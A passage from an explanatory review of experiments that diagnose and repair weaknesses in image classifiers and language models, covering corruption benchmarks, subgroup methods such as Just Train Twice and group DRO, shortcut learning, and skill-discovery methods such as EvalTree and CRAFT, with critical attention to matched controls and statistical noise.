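Recent methods still improve scores on the older corruptions. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained on computer-generated images, some of them altered to look like paintings. Combined with other augmentations, this reached 93.54% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, 74.9% on the CIFAR-100 version and 50.86% on the version for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

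The repainted pictures were less realistic by the usual measure, which compares the features of generated and real pictures. On CIFAR-100, the measured distance from real pictures rose from 3.3 with no repainting to between 9.6 and 13.1 at the settings that trained the best classifiers. The most realistic added pictures may therefore not be the most useful. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated pictures often have correct shapes but flawed textures, and that repainting stops the network from learning those textures.

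In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested networks on both the old and the dissimilar corruptions. The table shows mean corruption error, where lower is better. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen operation to each picture, and Mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels.

| Training method | Old corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
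| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern training recipe, ResNet-50 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

TrivialAugment did better than Mixup on the old corruptions but worse on the dissimilar ones, so the ranking again depends on the benchmark. AugMix helped about equally on both sets, unlike in the earlier experiment. But it reduced error on the old corruptions by only about 5%, compared with 15% in Mintun and colleagues' tests, so this version of AugMix may have been weaker.

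The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. It improved the score by 10.2 points on the old corruptions and 13.3 on the dissimilar ones, which is good evidence that robustness can extend beyond the original benchmark. However, it also raised accuracy on clean pictures from 75.7% to 80.7%, which probably accounts for part of the gains on corrupted ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of augmentation from the other changes.

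Yang and colleagues' own method changes the network's filters instead of adding training pictures. Early in training, it keeps the first-stage filters whose outputs change least when the pictures are corrupted, and replaces the others with rearranged copies of these. Adding this to AugMix improved the score on the old corruptions from 72.8 to 68.1 (lower is better), but slightly worsened the score on the dissimilar ones, from 74.8 to 75.4. With the modern recipe, the scores improved by 5.0 points on the old corruptions and 1.1 points on the dissimilar ones.

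The gains were not always smaller on the dissimilar set. For ConvNeXt, a newer type of network, the method improved the score by 3.0 points on that set and 2.9 points on the other. The paper's headline figure averages four benchmarks, two of which use the same 15 old corruptions. For AugMix, that average improved by 2.5 points despite the lack of progress on the dissimilar set. Both sets consist of artificial changes to pictures, so neither can replace tests on natural shifts or on newer benchmarks such as LAION-C.

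## Experiments that repair weak subgroups in image classifiers

Fog and noise can degrade any photograph, but many classifier failures affect only one kind of image, such as photos of blond men or of water birds on land. Developers try to improve accuracy on these groups by giving their existing images more weight in training or by adding real or generated ones. As with corruptions, we need to know whether targeting a group helps more than adding an equal amount of other data, and how it affects the other groups.

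### Waterbirds and CelebA

Many of these experiments use the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues prepared to test group DRO. The CelebA task is to classify people as blond or not blond.

| Waterbirds group | Training pictures | CelebA group | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Land birds on water | 184 | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
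| Water birds on water | 1,057 | Blond women | 22,880 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | Blond men | 1,387 |

The smallest group makes up about 1% of each training set. The test sets contain 642 water birds on land and 180 blond men. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the birds and 2.7 for the men, so a gap of two or three points between methods on CelebA may be due to chance.

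### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried using a first network's mistakes instead of these labels.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List every training picture it gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set in which each listed picture appears λ times and every other picture once.
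4. Train a second network on that set.
5. Try different stopping times, values of λ and training settings. Keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels.

The second network therefore minimises

λ · Σ (loss on listed pictures) + Σ (loss on all other pictures)

Early stopping matters because a fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on its training data, so the list would be nearly empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and accuracy dropped with much shorter or longer training.

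The table compares the method with two others that don't use group labels in training. CVaR DRO focuses at each step on the images with the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased, and the second gives more weight to images that are hard for the first.

| Worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
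|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 (96.0) | 64.4 (82.5) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 (91.2) | 77.2 (85.1) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, and 81% on CelebA. But on CelebA's test set of 19,962 photographs, its second network classified about 1,500 fewer people correctly than ordinary training did, while classifying at least 61 more blond men correctly. Group DRO did better on the worst group and lost much less average accuracy, so the lack of group labels hurt Just Train Twice's accuracy.

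On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 49 of the 56 water birds on land, but these made up only 19% of the list. The proportions that Liu and colleagues report imply roughly the following numbers. The last column shows the training set if each listed picture appeared 20 times.

| Waterbirds group | Original pictures | On the list | After repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,574 |
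| Land birds on water | 184 | 70 | 1,514 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 138 | 3,679 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 49 | 987 |

More than half of the listed pictures show water birds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network missed them because water birds of any kind are rare in training. Repeating the list therefore raises the share of birds on the "wrong" background, and also raises the share of water birds from 23% to about 48%. Both changes seem to matter, because worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers removed water birds on water from the list. On CelebA, about three quarters of the listed pictures showed blond women.

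The researchers did not run a matched control using a random list of the same length. In the closest test, on Waterbirds, they swapped each listed picture for a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 86.0%, which suggests that the mix of groups matters more than the choice of individual pictures. The test shows very little about water birds on land, though, because the list already held 49 of the 56 pictures in that group, so a random draw of 49 would mostly pick the same ones.

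The method also depends on group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than ordinary training with settings chosen for the worst group. The other two methods that train without group labels had the same problem, and worst-group accuracy for one of them, Learning from Failure, fell to 24.4% on CelebA.

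The labelled set can be small, though someone still has to know which groups to label. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 pictures, the result was still 86.9%. With a twentieth, it dropped to 76.0%, perhaps because so few of the remaining pictures showed water birds on land. On CelebA, the result was still 82.2% with 993 labelled photographs.

Developers who repeat the find-and-repair loop may lower accuracy if they update the list of failures too often. When Liu and colleagues updated the list during the second training run, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 77.1% with updates every 10 passes and 72.1% with updates every 20. It was 86.8% with updates every 30 passes and 88.6% with updates every 50. They could not explain why frequent updates did harm.

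### Simple balancing and last-layer retraining

If the mix of groups matters, developers with group labels can set it directly. The simple reweighting by group size that Sagawa and colleagues tested did slightly better than Just Train Twice on both datasets, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance. It works without a first network but requires a group label for every training picture.

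Class balancing needs no group labels in training. Developers either discard images from the larger class or draw from each class equally often, then train as usual. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) lists both among the methods that can improve accuracy on weak groups. Liu and colleagues note that class balancing did about as well as group DRO on a dataset of online comments.

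Class balancing helps when the weak group belongs to a rare class, as it does in both image datasets. It roughly doubles the share of water birds on land, from 1.2% to 2.5% of the pictures drawn, but 95% of water birds still appear on water. If the weak group belonged to the common class, balancing would make it rarer. Developers need some group labels to find out which case applies and to decide when to stop training.

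Last-layer retraining is based on the idea that an ordinary network may have learned to detect both the bird and the background, but may rely too much on the background when it combines them. If so, retraining only the final layer on more balanced data may be enough.

Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, divides the training data in two, trains the whole network on one part, and retrains the final layer on the other. The split matters because a network can memorise its few minority examples, and their activations are then a poor guide to how it will treat new ones. Nguyen found that the method compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice, whether group labels covered the training data or only the validation data. It adds just one setting to tune, the share of data in each part.

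*GH-ESD* reports results for last-layer retraining on slices found by algorithms rather than people. For every method except LADDER, the researchers retrained the final layer on the images that most and least resembled the discovered slices. LADDER instead trains a separate classifier for each slice and combines them.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD slices | 90.4 | 88.2 |
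| LADDER slices | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Domino slices | 89.8 | 82.7 |
| FACTS slices | 88.9 | 60.0 |

These scores are close to those of group DRO, except for the last two on CelebA. The source of the slices made a large difference on CelebA but no clear difference on Waterbirds, where the results differed by 1.5 points, about as much as repeated runs of a single method. There was no test with randomly chosen slices, so we can't tell how much of the Waterbirds result would have come from any retraining of the final layer.

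### Generating pictures of the weak group

Model Patching, which Goel and colleagues proposed in 2020, can add new examples of water birds on land instead of repeating the same 56 pictures. It trains a generator to turn a picture from one group into a picture from another group of the same class, for example by moving a water bird from water to land. The classifier then learns to give the original and the altered picture the same answer. The method needs group labels for all the training data, since the generator has to learn what separates the groups. A fair control would train the classifier on an equal number of altered pictures that stay in their original group.

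*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) presents failure directions, a four-step method that does not need group labels.

1. For each class, turn the validation pictures into lists of numbers with CLIP, as Domino does.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict, from those numbers, whether the original network gets the picture right. It computes a score h(x) = w·x + b, which is low for pictures the network tends to get wrong. The direction w runs from failures towards successes.
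3. Score many candidate captions along the same direction. If r stands for a plain caption such as "a photo of a cat" and c for a more detailed one, the method computes h((c − r)/‖c − r‖) and picks the detailed caption with the lowest score.
4. Give that caption to a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text, and add the results to the training data.

In CIFAR-10, the method identified white cats on grass as a hard subgroup of the cat class. It can find only one direction per class, so it works poorly when a class has two unrelated weaknesses.

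The researchers took a network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, added 100 generated pictures per class and retrained its last layer. They compared pictures made from the hard captions with a matched control, an equal number made from the plain captions. The pictures from hard captions raised accuracy more on the real test photographs closest to those captions. Targeting had no such advantage where the network was already strong, since pictures made from easy captions, such as a cat indoors, helped on the matching photographs no more than pictures from plain captions did.

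But adding either kind of generated picture slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 79.1% to 78.4% with the generic ones and 77.8% with the hard ones, so targeting roughly doubled the drop.

Real pictures had no such drawback in a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. Jain and colleagues made one subclass in each broad class rare, then used the failure direction to choose 100 additional real pictures per class from a separate pool. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0% with the chosen pictures and to 71.2% with random ones. The rare subclasses also gained more from the chosen pictures. Two thirds of the overall gain thus came from having more data, and targeting mainly helped the weak groups.

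They also tried reweighting on a version of CelebA where the task is to tell old people from young ones and most of the old people are men. They doubled the weight of training images that the linear classifier flagged as hard, and compared this with doubling the weight of the true minority groups.

| Accuracy (%) | No repair | Flagged pictures doubled | True minority doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
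| Old women | 54.2 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Young women | 91.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Old men | 90.4 | 90.1 | 87.2 |

Upweighting the flagged pictures helped the minority groups almost as much as using true group labels, and it reduced majority accuracy less. But both gains were small, and the minority groups remained more than 30 points behind. The original network had almost no training error, and in theory weights have little effect in that case. Doubling the weights is also a mild change. The experiment did not include random reweighting for comparison.

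### Choosing real pictures with HiBug2

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also selects real pictures, but it describes weak slices in words. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, clutter or brightness, and labels every picture with them. A search then checks these attributes alone and in combination, skips slices with fewer than ten pictures, and keeps those where performance is at least 20 points below average. It found 1,086 such slices for a classifier of five kinds of bear, including white teddy bears holding nothing, which the classifier confused with polar bears.

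To repair a model, the method labels a pool of new pictures and selects those that match the worst slices first. Chen and colleagues compared this selection with an equal number of random pictures from the same pool, and with HiBug, an earlier method that produces less consistent attributes.

| Score (%) | Bear classification | Human pose | Street objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.0 | 82.2 | 65.1 |
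| Random pictures | 81.7 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| HiBug | 83.2 | 83.1 | 67.3 |
| HiBug2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 68.3 |

The value of targeting varied a lot between tasks. Random pictures gave 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained on bears, but only 0.4 of the 3.2 points gained on cars and pedestrians. One reason may be that the bear classifier was trained on ImageNet, while the new and test pictures of bears came from web searches. Any web pictures would then help the classifier adjust to the test.

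The results are averages over five runs, and the test pictures were separate from those used to find the slices. Still, the bear test had only 250 pictures, so the 2.2-point gap between HiBug2 and random selection amounts to five or six pictures. The main experiment also reports only overall scores, so it's unclear how much the weak slices improved or whether others got worse.

### SafeFix and combinations of weaknesses

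Xu and colleagues published SafeFix, the image-editing repair described earlier, in August 2025. They tested it on lipstick detection in CelebA and on ImageNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its generator keeps the original photograph's outlines and changes attributes such as colour and texture. The filter rejects failed edits, such as one that turned the background reddish instead of the hair. About 70% of the edited CelebA pictures and slightly over 80% of the edited ImageNet10 pictures passed.

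The paper's comparison methods include something close to a matched control. Two of them prompt a diffusion model with text alone. One generates generic pictures of each class, and the other generates pictures with the weak attributes. The results below are for a ResNet-18.

| Overall accuracy (%) | CelebA, 1,000 added | ImageNet10, 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 90.68 | 71.81 |
| Generic pictures from text | 90.87 | 71.98 |
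| Targeted pictures from text | 90.93 | 73.27 |
| SafeFix | 91.69 | 74.08 |

With the same kind of generator, targeting made almost no difference on CelebA and added about 1.3 points on ImageNet10. SafeFix did better on both, but it also makes more realistic images. The researchers would have needed to test SafeFix edits aimed at random attributes to separate the effect of targeting from that of realism.

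One experiment used a CLIP classifier. Yellow hair and red hair were both rare, but CLIP did badly only on yellow hair. Adding images of yellow-haired people raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding images of red-haired people lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. This supports diagnosing the model before adding data, although the drop for red hair was only five of 621 photographs.

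Xu and colleagues also compared repairs aimed at one attribute with repairs aimed at several. They counted the rare slices that remained at least a point below average.

| Dataset | Pictures added | Weak slices |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet10 | None | 13 |
| ImageNet10 | Fabric objects | 10 |
| ImageNet10 | Pink objects | 9 |
| ImageNet10 | Pink fabric objects | 7 |
| CelebA | None | 10 |
| CelebA | Sad faces | 7 |
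| CelebA | Sad faces with red hair and brown skin | 4 |

Combining weak attributes in each picture removed more weak slices than targeting them one at a time, possibly because each added picture covers two or three weaknesses. On ImageNet10, the number of weak slices fell by six although the researchers targeted only two attributes, so some of the benefit may have spread to other slices.

However, one or two pictures can change these counts by moving a small slice across the one-point threshold. The accuracies on pink objects before and after the repair, for example, match 72 and 77 correct pictures out of 103. As with the red-hair result, the researchers found and scored the slices on the same photographs, and they did not report how many weak slices remain after adding untargeted pictures.

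Selecting by overall accuracy would have led to a different choice, because with 10,000 pictures added to CelebA, sad faces alone scored highest at 91.76%, compared with 91.71% for the three-way combination. But accuracy on sad faces, the targeted subgroup, was only 90.66%, which was still weak by the one-point rule. Xu and colleagues attribute this to remaining errors linked to hair colour.

Those two overall scores differ by ten photographs out of 20,000, and the ranking changes with the number of pictures. With 5,000 pictures, red hair with brown skin scored highest, at 91.92%, while the three-way combination scored 91.38%. The smaller number of weak slices is therefore a better argument for combining attributes than the overall score, but that result needs to be tested on new photographs.

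### Repairing an object detector

In object detection, a model must find and name each object in a picture, and it may miss a bicycle because someone is standing in front of it. *GH-ESD*, from December 2025, uses full sentences to describe slices, or subgroups, where such errors are common. A language model proposes descriptions, and a second model scores how well each object fits them. The method keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

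The researchers used one of the confirmed slices, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to repair a detector already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They fine-tuned it on 3,252 pictures containing bicycles, either in the ordinary way or with a version of group DRO. For group DRO, they grouped objects by class and by whether the picture was likely to contain a partly hidden bicycle.

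| Bicycle score (%) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO with the slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The gain looks large, but the two repairs used different settings on the same pictures. The learning rate for group DRO was five times as high, so the detector changed more at each step.

The paper's settings also let group DRO favour the failing slice only slightly. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.00001 × loss). Ten passes through 3,252 pictures in batches of 16 make about 2,000 updates. If one group's loss were higher than another's by 1 throughout, its weight would end up only about 2% higher. Most of the reweighting must therefore come from the starting weights, which count every group equally however many objects it contains. That could help bicycles by making them count as much as the people around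 them, whether or not anything hides them.

A fair control would use the same learning rate and divide the pictures at random instead of by slice. The results also cover only bicycles, so we don't know how detection of people, cars or other objects changed. We don't even know how much of the gain came from partly hidden bicycles.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, the background, and its standard test checks only for that one. Real images can contain several shortcuts. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied the problem of multiple shortcuts in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

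In the UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each matches the type of car in 95% of training pictures. When a method reduced reliance on one shortcut, networks tended to rely more on the other. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites this result as a reason to measure how shortcuts affect one another.

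Out of 10,000 such pictures, for example, both shortcuts would be right in about 9,025, exactly one would be right in about 950, and neither would be right in about 25. If developers give 19 times the weight to the 500 pictures with a misleading background, the background is right in only half of the weighted data, so it is useless as a clue. But the nearby object is still right in 475 of those 500 pictures, and in 95% of all the weighted data, so a network can lower its loss by relying on the object instead.

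UrbanCars labels both shortcuts, so its experiments directly test the one a repair doesn't target. Most experiments on the repairs above did not. The UrbanCars comparison was with ordinary training, not random reweighting, but random reweighting would leave both shortcuts as useful for classification as before.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where some networks use a watermark as a sign of the class "carton". Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of one network, each on pictures altered to break a different shortcut. Another small classifier predicts which type of alteration a new picture contains and combines the layers accordingly. The survey suggests a second approach, nullspace projection, which removes from a network's activations the directions that reveal an unwanted attribute. Both approaches require developers to know the shortcuts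 in advance, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* notes that the problem is harder when they don't.

A small experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a repair can also do harm without a second shortcut. They fine-tuned the bear classifier for 20 passes on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, a slice where it had been right only half the time.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
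|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0 | 87.5 |
| Slices sharing one of those attributes | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Pictures outside those slices | 82.9 | 79.1 |

The repair improved results on similar pictures but worsened them on dissimilar ones. Chen and colleagues think the network overfitted to the new pictures, which is plausible because all 20 had the same label. A network trained only on teddy bears can reduce its training error by predicting "teddy bear" more often, even for polar bears. Training on 20 random teddy bear pictures instead would have shown how much of the change came from the label alone, and mixing in the original training pictures might have prevented much of the damage.

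## Experiments on language tasks

Developers also repair language models by finding failures and training on them, but a weakness in language is harder to define than an image corruption such as fog. It may be a way of phrasing questions, a legal rule or a step in a calculation, and software cannot apply these at five levels of severity as it can with fog. Researchers therefore test transfer in other ways, such as changing the wording or switching to another benchmark in the same field.

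### Distractor sentences and inoculation

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested models that answer questions about a paragraph. They ended each paragraph with a new sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. For the question "Which city hosted the championship in 1998?", for example, the new sentence might name the city that hosted a different event in another year. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%.

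They then retrained one of the models on paragraphs with distractors added in the same way.

| F1 score (%) | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, with different false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on paragraphs with distractors recovered most of the lost score when the test distractors had the same form. When the distractor came at the start of the paragraph and contained a different kind of false answer, the same training recovered only 5 of about 41 points. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence. Image networks trained on one kind of noise similarly failed on another.

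A failure like this may come from a gap in the training data or from a limit of the model. Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith (2019) proposed a test for this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. Developers fine-tune the model on a small number of failure examples, then test it on new failure examples and on the original test set. There are three main results to look for:

- The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
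- The model still fails on the new examples. It may be unable to learn the skill, at least from this kind of data.
- The model does worse on the original test set. The failure examples probably differ from the original data in some other way, such as the mix of correct answers.

They applied this test to models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true" had confused the models. A little fine-tuning fixed this, but the models still struggled with spelling errors. The test is quick to run and can save developers from collecting thousands of examples that the model cannot learn from. But success on new examples of the same form does not show that the model will handle other forms. The retrained model in Jia and Liang's experiment would have passed, because it did well with distractors at the end of the passage and kept its score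 on the original data.

### Questions written to fool a model

Developers can collect more varied failures by asking people to write questions for a model to answer live, and keeping those it gets wrong. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik et al., 2021) reports a large randomised trial of this method. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or without one. Models trained on the first group's questions usually did better than those trained on the second group's on other datasets of trick questions, but they did worse on a broad collection of ordinary datasets from other sources.

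The trial used a single round of collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, updating the model as they went so that writers had to find new weaknesses. On a test set written by experts, models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples.

More rounds may explain the better result, since one round can collect many examples of whatever trick fools the current model. But the tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues limited their study to a small set of passages and tested models on that material, while Kaushik and colleagues tested transfer to unrelated datasets, where even twenty rounds might not have helped.

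### How EvalTree finds weak skills

Both approaches need people to think of the weakness or write the failing examples. Newer methods use a language model for much of that work. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions in an existing benchmark into a tree of skills.

1. Describe. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires.
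2. Embed. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding, as Domino does with images.
3. Split. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way until no good split remains.
4. Name. Working upward from single questions, a language model summarises the skills in each group.

Each group is a node of the tree, and the model's accuracy can differ widely between nodes. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the problems on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

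EvalTree picks weak nodes by working down from the top of the tree and running a statistical test at each node. It selects a node if the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the developer sets, both on the node and on each of its direct children with at least 20 questions. The requirement on children prevents EvalTree from reporting "algebra" when the model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic. It moves down to the children instead.

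The test is stricter on smaller nodes. With a threshold of 40%, a node of 20 questions counts as weak only if the model got three or fewer right (15%), while a node of 50 can have up to 13 right (26%). However, the method runs the test at many nodes without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the reported weaknesses may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest choosing a lower threshold to allow for this.

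EvalTree tests its method on made-up results for an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses. In one version, the model got 70% of ordinary problems right but only 14% of those involving one planted weakness. On average, 71% of the questions under each weakness EvalTree reported involved a planted weakness, and its list covered 81% of all the questions that did. A method that shows a language model 50 failures and 50 successes and asks what distinguishes them covered 95%, but only 48% of the questions under its reported weaknesses involved a planted one. Its descriptions were too broad, such as "properties of polynomials" where the planted weakness was one particular formula for their roots. Real weaknesses probably cause smaller drops in accuracy than 70% to 14%, which would make them harder to find.

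### EvalTree's result on mathematics

Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree on 4,000 MATH problems to find nine areas where Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was weak. They kept 1,000 other problems for testing. They then fine-tuned Llama on 128 new problems, with solutions, that GPT-4o mini wrote in those areas. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 128 problems that GPT-4o mini wrote from a general description of mathematical reasoning.

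Training on the targeted problems raised accuracy by 3.7 points, from 48.7% to 52.4%. This was 2.5 times the gain from general problems, which was about 1.5 points, so targeting accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 points. The targeted problems also worked slightly better than problems taken directly from the 4,000, although those came from the same source as the test.

A similar experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, raised another model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%. When the researchers instead built the tree by merging similar questions two at a time, the programming score rose only to 33.4%, while the mathematics score was about the same as before, at 52.9%.

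The mathematics result is an average over five training runs with a standard error of 0.28 points, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain it. But the test problems were a random sample from the same benchmark used to find the weaknesses, and GPT-4o mini was given five of the benchmark's problems as examples each time it wrote a new one. The experiment shows that targeting can raise a score on the same kind of test. The result is also a single overall score, so we can't tell how much the nine weak areas improved or whether others got worse.

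### CRAFT: grading parts of an answer

Gupta, Wang and colleagues published the best-controlled test of this approach, *CRAFT*, in July 2026. They argue that whole questions are too coarse a unit. A model may fail a question about a company's accounts because it picked the wrong line of the cash-flow statement, made an arithmetic error or left out the units, and each of these mistakes needs different practice.

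Their method uses rubrics, lists of requirements that a good answer must meet. It starts from PRBench, a collection of professional questions with rubrics. PRBench has 629 finance questions with 10,806 requirements and 532 legal questions with 9,637. A language model describes the skill behind each requirement, and the method sorts these skills into a tree, as EvalTree does with questions. Because a question has about 17 or 18 requirements on average, it can appear in many parts of the tree.

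The target model then answers every question, and another model judges which requirements each answer meets. CRAFT computes a pass rate for every node that covers more than 30 requirements. It first selects the nodes with very low pass rates, then gradually raises the limit until it has enough nodes. It excludes the nodes above and below each selected node to avoid covering the same weakness twice.

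Unlike EvalTree, this procedure has no significance test. A pass rate of 50% measured on 31 requirements has a standard error of about 9 points, and more if several requirements come from the same answers. Some nodes may therefore have been selected because their pass rates were low by chance. This would make the training data less targeted, but it wouldn't inflate the final scores, because Gupta and colleagues tested on separate benchmarks.

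For each weak node, a language model wrote 40 new prompts, and a stronger "teacher" model answered them. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on the resulting examples and compared CRAFT with two alternatives. One selected weak questions with EvalTree, and the other, a matched random control, started from randomly chosen questions in the same field. All three methods were limited to 1,000 examples and used the same teacher and training settings.

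They tested the results on 13 benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law. None shared questions with PRBench, and all required multiple-choice answers, classifications, short extracts or numbers rather than the long written answers PRBench requires.

| Average score (%) | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
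| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Law, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Law, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Law, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Law, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT beat random data in all eight rows, by 3.1 points on average. Two of the four models, Qwen3-4B and Llama, account for most of the average gain. The gains for the other two were between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

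EvalTree beat random data by only 0.7 points on average and did worse in three rows. Targeting questions the model was weak on therefore did not give a reliable gain here, although it had worked well on MATH, possibly because the MATH test had the same kind of questions as the diagnosis and these benchmarks did not.

### How far to trust the CRAFT result

The averages hide large losses. These are the finance scores for Qwen3-8B:

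| Score (%) | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (questions about company filings) | 21.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| TAT-QA (calculations from tables and text) | 48.8 | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| ConvFinQA (arithmetic over several questions) | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| FiQA-SA (positive or negative tone) | 71.8 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| FOMC (central-bank policy stance) | 52.1 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
| MLESG (environmental and social topics) | 38.0 | 39.7 | 44.0 |

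Compared with random data, CRAFT's data raised the model's classification scores by 6 to 10 points but lowered its scores on two benchmarks that involve reading company reports, TAT-QA by 12 points and FinanceBench by 9. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 15 points on TAT-QA from the same method, so the type of task alone doesn't explain the losses. Across all models and benchmarks, CRAFT beat random data in 38 of 52 comparisons.

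Gupta and colleagues don't report the models' scores before fine-tuning, so we know that CRAFT's data usually gave better results than random data, but not that it improved the models. Fine-tuning on 1,000 long answers could make a model worse at multiple-choice tests, and CRAFT's data might just do less damage than random data.

After training on EvalTree's data, Gemma scored 15.8% on the MBE, an American bar exam with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores so far below guessing is probably often failing to give an answer that the scoring program can read. If so, part of the difference between methods may come from how well the models follow the test's format rather than how well they can answer legal questions.

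The researchers sampled answers from each trained model several times, but the reported margins also leave out variation between training runs. In a later comparison, they report a second set of averages for CRAFT on two of the models, which differ from the first by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The 8.4-point gain for Qwen3-4B in finance is well above that range, while the gains for Gemma and Qwen3-8B are within it.

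That later comparison tested whether CRAFT should look for weaknesses at a single level of the tree. Choosing nodes from any level beat the better of two fixed levels in all four cases, by 0.2 to 6.7 points. A broad weakness may be spread over many small nodes, and a large node's average can hide a narrow one.

The random control removes both the targeting and the tree. CRAFT gives its prompt writer a description of one skill and its neighbours, which might produce clearer or more varied prompts even if the skill is not weak. A control like Dobhal and Singh's shuffled budgets would remove only the targeting, by generating 1,000 examples from randomly chosen nodes of the same tree.

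### A model's own failures

CRAFT diagnoses each model separately. This takes more work than building one set of difficult examples for every model, so it matters whether the models' weaknesses differ. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested this in *Learn from Weaknesses* with agents that operate desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

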